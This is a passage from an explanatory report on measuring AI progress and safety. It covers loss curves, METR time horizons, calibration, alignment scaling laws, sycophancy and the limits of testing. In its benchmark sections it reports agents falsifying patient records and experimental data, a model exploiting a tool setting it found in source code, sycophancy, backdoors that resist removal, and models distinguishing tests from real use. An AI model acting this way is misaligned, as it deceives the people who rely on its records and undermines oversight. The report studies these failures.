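Better algorithms and data may have contributed too. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as earlier models, extra compute could fully explain their lower loss. If they lay below it, OpenAI must have found better methods. Outsiders cannot check because the company's chart gives dates but no compute.

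AI systems may also have sped up the research that produced these models. This is hard to test from outside a company, and even access to one may not settle it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was accelerating research there. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

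Delayed scaling is the best supported of these explanations, but it does not exclude the others. If it is the main cause, the decline should slow once OpenAI has used its backlog of research and compute, whereas if AI assistance is the main cause, the fast decline could continue or speed up.

### Anthropic's record

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December 2026, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's assessment of it. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. One would expect this difference if OpenAI was catching up after a delay that Anthropic had avoided.

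The two curves don't show which company has the better base model, because the companies measured loss on different texts. Repetitive code is easier to predict than varied prose, so a weak model tested on code can have a lower loss than a strong model tested on prose. The slopes can't be compared either, since a fall of 0.05 in loss may be a large improvement on one text and a small one on another.

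### What loss leaves out

The published losses describe base models, so they don't reflect post-training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist and lead author on the 2020 scaling study, writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased what the company's models could do but hardly changed their loss. OpenAI makes a similar point about reasoning. According to overfeed.news, letting a model write out its thoughts does not reduce its perplexity but can help it solve much harder problems.

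To measure such gains, researchers need a score that covers many abilities. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number. A plain average would not work, because models take different tests and some tests are much harder than others. The index instead uses item response theory, a set of statistical methods that also underlies many school exams. These methods estimate the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each test together. A simple version for benchmarks is

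$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-d)}}$$

where θ is the model's ability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* sets how quickly scores rise with ability. If *d* is 150 and *a* is 0.1, a model with an ability of 140 scores 27%, one with 150 scores 50%, and one with 160 scores 73%. Two models that never took the same test can still be on one scale if other models took both tests.

The index's scale gives GPT-5 a value of 150. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out that the index is not tied to any quantity outside the tests. This lets it combine many benchmarks but makes the result harder to interpret. A gain of five points means a model does better on the tests in the index, but it does not directly measure how much more work the model could do.

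Models with nearly equal losses can have very different scores. Epoch AI gives o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, a score of 147. GPT-4o scores roughly 20 points lower, though its base model had a similar loss. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 155, but OpenAI's base-model loss had barely improved since GPT-4. The loss therefore did not reflect most of OpenAI's progress over nearly three years.

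Ivanov based the estimate of progress at fixed perplexity on 19 open reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model on text from after all the models' training data ended, and adjusted for differences in tokenizers. A simple formula then predicted a model's index score from two things, its base model's loss and its release date:

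$$\text{index} = c_0 + c_1 \times \text{loss} + c_2 \times \text{date}$$

The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores. The value of *c*₂ was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. Two models built on equally good base models but released 18 months apart would therefore differ by about 10 points. The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, and dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives Ivanov's figure of 52%.

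The release date stands in for everything that changed apart from the loss, including better post-training and longer reasoning, but also any training aimed at the benchmarks. Nineteen models are too few to separate these causes, and restricting the analysis to one company's models could change the estimate considerably.

### Two accelerations at different times

The Epoch index also accelerated in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI warns against attributing this to any one change, because several happened within a few months. Companies used more reinforcement learning, and models began to write out their reasoning and use more computing power for each answer. Another measure, based on a programming test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That test allows models only five attempts and no external tools, conditions that Epoch suggests recent reinforcement learning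 has not focused on.

OpenAI's loss was nearly flat when the Epoch index sped up in 2024. When the loss began falling faster in 2026, neither the Epoch index nor METR's own index of capabilities showed a break. In a short note on 5 December 2026, which Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers suggest this may be because a model's score depends both on how well its base model predicts text and on how effectively it uses many output tokens. A model that predicts each token no better than the previous model did can still score higher if it makes good use of a long chain of reasoning. Both indexes let models use many output tokens, so they reflect either kind of progress, while the loss reflects only better prediction.

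This would explain the gains of 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI's models learned to reason at length. Explaining 2026 requires the further assumption that better use of output tokens contributed less just as better prediction suddenly contributed more, so that the total kept rising at the old pace. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis and says its notes get less review than its reports. One test would be to limit all the models to the same small number of output tokens. If the hypothesis is right, the break in the loss should then also appear in their scores.

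Observers also disagree about why progress on the indexes has sped up. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR found this acceleration on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), suggests instead that Anthropic may simply have scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning a year later than OpenAI did, since each company's progress sped up only once. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to help much with research, and Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor in late 2025.

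Looking only at the leading model at each date would hide this, because the combined curve mixes two companies' histories. OpenAI's models led for a while after the first acceleration, and Anthropic's caught up after the second.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses ability in a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian describe how METR calculated it for 228 software tasks:

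1. Software engineers attempted each task, typically about four times in all. METR averaged the times of the successful attempts, using the geometric mean. For 29% of tasks it had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's value.
2. Each AI model attempted the tasks on its own, usually several times, and a program judged whether it had succeeded.
3. METR fitted a curve to each model's results:

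$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

Here *p* is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person *t* minutes, α describes the model's ability, and β describes how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half, so its base-2 logarithm is α/β. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6 would succeed at about 77% of tasks that take a person 15 minutes and 23% of tasks that take four hours. Its 80% horizon would be only about 12 minutes.

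The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model takes. A model with a one-hour horizon is closer to one that reliably does half of the one-hour tasks and reliably fails at the rest than to one with an even chance at each. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model repeated a task, it either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

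METR does not publish a time horizon for 99% success, although many uses would require that level of reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones, for which dependable human times are hard to get. A few broken tasks could also distort the result.

### How fast the horizon doubles

METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's later update, discussed in *METR Time Horizons*, gave about 3.5 months for recent models. The horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 a year if it doubles every seven months, and by a factor of about 10 if it doubles every 3.5 months. Growing from five hours to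 40 hours takes three doublings, or 21 months at the old rate and less than 11 at the new one.

Two reanalyses from late 2026 tested how much these numbers depend on METR's methods. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the human times, which METR had treated as exactly known. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

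The growth rate is sturdier because many errors affect all the horizons alike. If a horizon *h* grows as *h*₀2^(*x*/*T*), where *x* is time and *T* is the doubling time, and every estimate is too high by a factor *k*, then

$$\log_2(kh) = \log_2 k + \log_2 h_0 + \frac{x}{T}$$

The error moves the line up or down on the chart, but its slope is still 1/*T*. An error that changes with task length would alter the slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to stronger engineers. Those engineers would finish faster than average ones, so METR would have underestimated the horizons of recent models more than those of older ones, and the true growth would be faster.

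Nguyen and Fithian questioned the assumption in METR's formula that doubling the time a task takes people always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. When they let the data determine the relation, tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one could therefore take much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Their new curves predicted held-out results better than METR's. The horizon estimates changed most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and some moved outside METR's original 95% intervals. Nguyen and Fithian did not challenge the exponential growth.

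They also found that METR's published horizons almost exactly match a rescaled measure of general ability that does not use the converted human times. METR's line may therefore be a good measure of improvement in software skills but a poorer measure of how long a task the models can do. The longest tasks took people about 30 hours. If difficulty rises more slowly or more steeply with human time beyond that point, the horizon will grow faster or slower, respectively, even if the models keep improving at the same rate.

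### Abilities that outgrow the tests

By early 2026 the best models had solved so many of METR's tasks that the remaining ones could hardly distinguish between them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap of over three and a half doublings, or about a year of progress at the recent rate of growth.

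A leading model's horizon can depend on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) counted only 14 in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so solving one or two more would have raised a model's horizon noticeably. Most of these tasks involved cybersecurity or training machine learning models, and OpenAI has said it trains specifically for such abilities. This training can raise a model's horizon even if the company isn't trying to do so, and it may help much less with other kinds of work.

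In November 2026, METR published results on harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The added tasks include some that are much longer and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving on tasks that a program can check. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

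Such tasks require human judges, who are slower and less consistent than a program. Dropping these tasks would make the trend look smoother and more favourable to the models. METR had already found that AI agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic checks scored it.

### Forecasting without a known cause

In January 2026, Cotra used the horizon trend to forecast the time horizon of the best model at the end of the year. The long-run rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March, after Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at 12 hours, Cotra considered the forecast much too low. The extrapolation had correctly predicted continued rapid growth but could not show which doubling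 time would apply.

Forecasts become less reliable when they depend on more than one trend. Some forecasters estimate newer models' METR time horizons by converting their scores on the Epoch index into hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such estimates with the research tasks that models complete inside AI companies. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A smooth trend on one set of tasks therefore can't be used to predict the level of performance on another. METR may still have measured its own tasks well, since the internal tasks are messier and differ from METR's in many ways.

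Trends are most useful for short-term forecasts of the same measure, as long as companies keep doing roughly what they have been doing. Even if a forecast is correct, a developer cannot use it to predict what would happen after a deliberate change, such as a halt to larger pretraining runs, because the trend does not separate the effect of pretraining from the effects of other changes.

Forecasts based on OpenAI's loss depend heavily on the unknown cause. The company expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, its models would reach that range in roughly five or six months if the loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year. At the long-run average of about 0.04 a year, it would take one and a half to two years, and at the earlier rate of 0.022, about three. The published record is compatible with all three rates, so a developer preparing safeguards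 for those abilities would have to plan for the earliest date.

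## Tests of behaviour in finished models

Developers give the finished model many tasks and count how often it expresses uncertainty, flatters its users or breaks rules to reach a target, because loss curves and indexes of ability don't measure these behaviours. Some patterns recur in models from several companies, such as a tendency to be overconfident on hard questions and to agree too readily with the user. But larger and newer models are not reliably safer, and some of the measured improvement in safety comes from greater general ability rather than greater caution.

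### What it takes to establish a regularity

A single conversation can show that a model is capable of a behaviour, but researchers need many prompts to measure how often it occurs. If a model misbehaves on 30% of prompts of some kind, an estimate from 100 such prompts will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and one from 1,000 by about 1.5. These figures assume that the prompts are independent, so 1,000 rewordings of a few questions provide much less evidence. Rewordings do help researchers check whether the behaviour depends on the wording.

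Researchers also need a control, a version of each prompt that differs only in the feature they are studying. To test for flattery, they should ask the same question with and without the user's opinion. They should test models from several developers. They should also fix the scoring rule before anyone sees the results, because someone who tries enough measures will eventually find one that gives a clear trend. Some researchers therefore preregister their studies, which means publishing the plan in advance.

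### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Researchers check this by sorting answers into bands by confidence and comparing each band's average confidence with its accuracy.

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 48 of them right (80%). It gives another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 26 right (65%). Its average confidence is 78% and its accuracy is 74%, so it seems overconfident by only 4 points. This understates the problem, because underconfidence in one band cancels some of the overconfidence in the other. The expected calibration error (ECE) adds up the gaps without letting them cancel:

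$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\bigr| = 0.6\times0.10+0.4\times0.05 = 0.08$$

Here *n*_m is the number of answers in band *m* and *n* is the total.

Early base models were well calibrated, at least in the probabilities they gave to multiple-choice answers, but post-training made their calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) credits this finding to several studies, including one by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022 and OpenAI's report on GPT-4. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that calibration got worse even when accuracy improved.

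*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why pretraining produces calibration that nobody trained for. Suppose a base model assigns 70% probability to one of two possible answers on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss on those answers is 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673, so pretraining tends to remove the error. But the model can make this adjustment only if it can tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with each answer, which is easy for a one-word answer but hard when the answer comes after a long chain of reasoning.

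To test this, the Apple team asked models from four families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, each question many times. They grouped answers with the same meaning and treated the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step. Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated with any style of answer.

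Ordinary scoring may also encourage overconfidence. Most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore gains 0.3 points on average by guessing, and developers who train for high scores reward guessing.

### Confidence in recent models

Users rarely see a model's internal probabilities, so recent studies mostly ask the model to state its confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models from five companies, found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, as people usually are.

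The researchers varied difficulty without changing the kind of question by asking models to guess the age at which someone would die, given their sex and current age. The models also stated the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers calculated the real probability from official life tables. For the one-year range, the average stated probability was 34.2%, but the real figure was 9.6%. In all 11 models, overconfidence grew with difficulty. Reasoning models were much better calibrated on this test, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models. This is compatible with the Apple result, because a model can judge its answer after reasoning even if it could not have predicted that answer at the start.

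ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 newer models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and used the Brier score:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

where *p* is the stated probability that the answer is right and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly reports 25% confidence will score 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. Five models did worse than the honest guesser. Larger models beat smaller ones of the same generation, but one of the newest models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was the worst of all at 0.367.

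The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. A model that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.21, where 0 is a perfect score. Larger models may therefore score better partly because they answer more questions correctly.

Calibration also varies between models of similar ability and between tasks. On a test of filling gaps in proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measured an ECE of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 but 0.27 for Gemini 3, the second-best model at the task. When GPT-5.2 was most confident, its confidence was off by less than 1 point. GPT-5.6-sol, a later OpenAI model, was much less well calibrated on a different task, in which agents answered questions from documents. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that it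 gave 123 answers with an average confidence of 98.5%, which would imply about two mistakes, but made 21.

Developers can train for calibration directly by rewarding a model when its stated confidence matches its results. *CALIBER* (2026) did this for confidence stated both before and after reasoning. A model's calibration therefore depends partly on whether its developer made it a goal.

### Measuring whether safety gets harder with scale

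Researchers have also asked whether safety-relevant behaviour improves as models grow. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reviewed earlier studies and found trends in both directions. In one study, for example, larger post-trained models were harder to provoke into harmful answers, while other studies found larger models more likely to echo the user's opinions. Canale therefore treats each behaviour separately and measures how much work it takes to correct:

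$$B(N) = a\,N^{\alpha}$$

*B* is the training compute needed to bring a bad behaviour below a fixed limit, and *N* is the number of parameters. *B* grows more slowly than *N* if α is below 1, and faster if α is above 1. Canale preregistered the experiments and the rule for judging them. Under that rule, a result would count as undetermined unless the whole confidence interval for α lay below 0.9, between 0.9 and 1.1, or above 1.1.

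The main experiment used seven Qwen2.5 base models from Alibaba, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Canale fine-tuned them all in the same way and counted a correction only if the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than 2 points. Each question had two possible answers. One set of questions measured sycophancy, defined here as choosing the answer that matched the views of a user described in the prompt. A second set measured false answers to factual questions, and a third measured answers that expressed risky dispositions, such as a wish for power or wealth. Canale also planted a backdoor in five post-trained Qwen2.5 models and tried to remove it, both with and without knowing the trigger.

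| Behaviour | Rate before correction, smallest to largest model | Exponent α (interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 61% to 96% | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | Undetermined |
| False answers | 53% to 12% | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | Cost grows more slowly than the model |
| Risky dispositions | 37% to 48%, no trend | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | Cost grows more slowly than the model |
| Backdoor, known trigger | Almost 100% at every size | 1.01 (−0.15 to 2.17) | Undetermined |
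| Backdoor, unknown trigger | Almost 100% at every size | Could not be estimated | Undetermined |

With an exponent of 0.48, correcting the dispositions of a model 144 times larger takes about 11 times as much compute. For sycophancy, the interval runs from 13 to about 550 times as much.

Some predictions failed. The 72-billion-parameter model needed 2,048 to 4,096 examples to correct its sycophancy, far more than the curve fitted to the smaller models had predicted. Canale had run only one seed at that size. Two more seeds, added later, needed just 128 to 256 examples, as the curve had predicted, so the failure came from one unusual run. The verdict on sycophancy remained undetermined even with the new seeds.

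The favourable results also weakened under further checks. Leaving out the models below 3 billion parameters raised the exponent for dispositions from 0.48 to 0.71, so correction may get harder relative to size among larger models. For false answers, the largest model started at 12%, close to the 10% limit, so it had little to correct. When Canale instead required each model to halve its starting rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 (measured in a comparable way) to 0.57, and the verdict became undetermined. A preregistered repeat on Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters gave the same two favourable verdicts, but the one on dispositions depended on the smallest model.

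The backdoor result matters most to a developer who suspects tampering. When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every model size, but when the trigger was unknown, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models.

### Plans that are safer because they work

A model can also seem safer simply because it is more capable. Suppose someone tells a robot to put down a knife and mentions that a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table would complete the task but endanger the child, so a safe plan would put it in a drawer. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) built 12,279 tasks of this kind and tested 23 models on 1,044 of the harder ones. A program checked whether each plan worked and whether it caused harm, so no person or model had to judge.

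Planning ability is the share of tasks for which a model's plan reaches the goal. Safety is the share for which the plan reaches the goal without causing harm. Safety intention is the share for which the plan avoids harm, whether or not it would work. Among 18 open models with 3 to 671 billion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added 26.8 percentage points to planning ability, 12.0 to safety and 4.5 to safety intention. Safety therefore rose at 0.45 times the rate of planning ability (95% interval 0.34 to 0.55), and safety intention at 0.17 times the rate (95% interval 0.05 to 0.34).

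Across all 23 models, safety was almost exactly planning ability multiplied by safety intention. The fact that safety rose at 0.45 times the rate of planning ability therefore doesn't by itself show that models became more careful. The same would happen if every model, regardless of size, avoided harm in 45% of its plans. The open models' safety intention ranged from 38% to 57%, and most of their gain in safety came from writing more plans that worked.

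A model can no longer become safer in this way once nearly all its plans work. Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a working plan for only 0.4% of tasks, but more than 28% of its plans were dangerous. It was still one of three commercial reasoning models that scored 71 to 81% on safety intention, much higher than the rest. Reasoning alone does not explain their advantage, because turning it on raised the safety of one DeepSeek model by 37 points but lowered that of two Qwen3 models by 5 and 12 points.

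### Rule-breaking under pressure to perform

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent a target that it cannot reach honestly. In one scenario, the agent must invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. Another 25 have a laboratory value of 10.5, above the limit of 10.0. The agent can edit the records. The model MiniMax M2.7 overwrote all 25 values and described this as fixing data errors.

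The benchmark has 40 scenarios, each with two versions of the instructions, and its current edition covers 12 models, many from 2026. The share of runs with deliberate violations ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. A model with no violations in the 40 scenarios could still commit them in up to about 9% of similar scenarios.

Model size had no consistent effect on how often models broke rules. The 20-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's gpt-oss broke rules in 28.8% of runs, and the 120-billion-parameter version did so in 36.2%. In one case, the larger version read the source code of its tools and found a setting it could exploit, while the smaller one ran the tools as instructed. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 showed the opposite trend, with 43.8% for the 27-billion-parameter version and 28.8% for the much larger Max version.

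The evidence is stronger for Qwen3.6 than for gpt-oss. In 10 of the 80 paired runs, only the larger gpt-oss model broke the rules, and in 4 only the smaller one did. If size made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 18% of the time. For Qwen3.6 the split was 1 to 13 in favour of the larger model, which would very rarely happen by chance. But the two Qwen models may differ in more than size.

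Newer models were not reliably safer either. Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors. The violation rate fell in five families and rose in four. Only two changes were clearly larger than sampling error, and both were increases. GPT's rate rose from 6.3% to 21.2% between versions 5.1 and 5.5, and Grok's rose from 40.0% to 62.8% between versions 4.1 and 4.20.

*SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which tests how reasoning models respond to harmful requests, also found no steady trend with size. The overall safety score of the Qwen3 models rose from 37 at 0.6 billion parameters to 76 at 30 billion, then fell to 54 at 235 billion. That score combines ten measures, one of which rewards complex responses, so its exact value is hard to interpret. The refusal rates are easier to interpret. The 30-billion-parameter model explicitly refused about 70% of the requests,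 and the largest model refused about 20%.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy means agreeing with the user against the evidence. Studies reviewed by Canale found that it increased with size in several model families, including Google's PaLM at up to 540 billion parameters. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found it in assistants from several developers and linked it to the human ratings used in post-training. Raters sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to a correct one, and reinforcement learning then strengthens the model's tendency to agree. Sycophancy also affects calibration, because the model adjusts its confidence to suit the user's beliefs.

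Human ratings cannot be the only cause of this agreement, because the Qwen2.5 models that matched the user's views in 61 to 96% of answers were base models, which are not trained on such ratings. A model trained to predict text may learn that when someone states their views, an answer that matches them is more likely to follow.

But that rise with size came mostly from political questions, many of which have no agreed answer, so it measures how often models agree with the user more than how often they do so against the evidence. On questions about philosophy and language research, even models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters agreed almost every time. The 2,000 test items were versions of only 55 questions. Canale did not test the corrected models by asking each question without the user's view, with it, and with the opposite view, which would have been the most informative control.

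A recent study of models that interpret images separates sycophancy from ability more clearly. Canale reports that visual sycophancy, in which the model gives in to the user, rose from 72.4% to 95.3% between the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, while answers based on habits of language instead of the picture fell from 27.5% to 4.7%.

Training can change sycophancy quickly in either direction. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model fawning. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. In Canale's experiment, a few hundred examples were usually enough to teach the larger models to keep their original answers when the user's views were added to the prompt. But all the tests offered two fixed answers, so the correction may not carry over to open conversation.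 The comparison of assistants is several years old, and developers have changed their training since. It is good evidence that sycophancy is a common tendency, but not of how often current assistants give in.

### How wording and scoring can create or hide a trend

In the rule-breaking benchmark, the wording of the instructions affected how two of the models ranked and how much difference model size made. One version of each scenario's instructions demands that the agent reach the target, and the other only describes the reward for reaching it. GPT-5.5 broke rules slightly more often than the small gpt-oss model when the instructions only described the reward (25.0% against 22.5%), but half as often when they demanded the result (17.5% against 35.0%). The gap between the small and large gpt-oss models was 5 percentage points when the instructions only described the reward and 10 when they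 demanded the result.

The setting can matter even more. In two scenarios with nearly the same check of experimental data, the models falsified the result in 66.7% of runs when the agent was preparing a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when it was preparing a grant renewal. Post-training may make models more sensitive to wording in general. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that rephrasing a question changed the answers of Llama 2's chat version more than those of its base model.

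Rankings also depend on what counts as a failure. Of the 12 models, Llama 4 Maverick had the second-lowest rate of deliberate violations but the third-highest average severity score. The average includes careless mistakes, which the violation rate excludes.

Researchers often use other models as judges. Li and colleagues used four, and each pair agreed on whether a run was a violation in 86.5 to 95.1% of cases. Three of the four found fewer violations in their own runs than the other judges did. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, found violations in 38.8% of its own runs, while the other judges found them in 43.8%. The team therefore excluded each judge from scoring its own runs, but no person checked the scores. If a judge misses more of the failures of stronger models because those failures are subtler, behaviour will seem to improve as models get stronger even when it has not.

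A safety benchmark can also partly measure general ability. Canale cites a study that found many safety benchmarks to be highly correlated with general ability and training compute, so almost any stronger model will look safer on them. Researchers can reduce this problem by scoring ability and safety separately, as Zhang and colleagues did with planning ability and safety intention. The MASK benchmark measures a model's knowledge separately from whether the model reports that knowledge honestly. On that benchmark, larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

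### Which regularities recur across developers

The table sorts the main patterns by how widely researchers have found them.

| Pattern | Evidence | How general it is |
|---|---|---|
| Base models are calibrated and post-training disturbs this | Four model families and GPT-4 | Recurs across developers |
| Overconfidence grows with difficulty | All 11 models, from five companies | Recurs, but much weaker in reasoning models |
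| Models agree too readily with the user | Assistants from several developers, and Qwen base models | Recurs, but training can change it quickly |
| Safety in planning is ability multiplied by intention | 23 models | Recurs, but on one benchmark |
| Correcting some faults gets cheaper relative to model size | Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | Known for one developer's models |
| Larger models break fewer rules | Qwen3.6, but not gpt-oss | Depends on the recipe |
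| Newer models break fewer rules | Mixed results in nine families | Depends on the recipe |
| Reasoning makes plans safer | One DeepSeek model, but not two Qwen3 models | Depends on the recipe |

Emergent misalignment is harder to place, because researchers have produced it in several model families but its strength varies widely.

Behaviours that recur across models tend to come from practices that developers share. All developers pretrain on next-token prediction, and most use human ratings and benchmarks that reward guessing. A developer can therefore expect a new model to be overconfident and somewhat sycophantic, but only testing will show how much. Developers can't predict whether a new model will break rules more or less often than its predecessor, so they have to repeat that test for every new model, even if only its size has changed.

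## How far test results carry over to real use

A model that passes all ten thousand of a developer's test prompts could still fail hundreds of times a day once people are sending it millions of prompts a day. That estimate assumes the tests resemble real use, but models have become good at telling the two apart. Developers can better estimate the rates of fairly common failures by testing a new model on real conversations people had with its predecessor.

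### What a clean set of tests can rule out

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of its uses, and a developer runs *n* independent tests. The chance that no test reveals a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean result, the developer looks for the rate at which such luck would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

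The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If *n* independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | up to 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | up to 3,000 |
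| 10,000 | 0.03% | up to 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | up to 1 |

The last column gives upper limits, and the true numbers could be much lower or even zero. A single failure in the tests raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, which for 10,000 tests means 470 failures a day. Rewordings of the same question hardly count as independent tests.

Whether 300 failures a day are acceptable depends on the kind of failure. A company can tolerate 300 wrong dates, but not 300 people getting working instructions for a weapon.

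### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

In 1993 the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed how severe this limit is for safety-critical software. Designers of flight-control computers aimed for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours of failure-free operation, which is about 340,000 years for one computer or 340 years for a thousand running in parallel.

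Their argument does not depend on the choice of 95%. Suppose engineers start with no idea of the failure rate and treat every rate as equally likely. If the system then runs for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

Engineers whose system has run without failure can give it only an even chance of running that long again. By the equivalent formula for separate tests, a model that has passed 10,000 tests without a failure has about a 50% chance of getting through the next 10,000 uses without one, and about a 1% chance of getting through the next million. Engineers who start out confident in the system will calculate better odds, but the improvement comes from their starting belief, not from the tests.

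Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as good development practice, experience with earlier products and mathematical proof. They concluded that such evidence could strengthen the case for a system, but not enough to justify claiming a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours.

Developers can use a program to send a language model millions of test prompts quickly. But people or other models must judge the answers, and the count of tests starts again from zero whenever the developer changes the model.

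The rule of three, like Littlewood and Strigini's argument, depends on the tests being a random sample of real use. If they are not, even three million tests without a failure can't rule out frequent failures on a kind of prompt the tests left out.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

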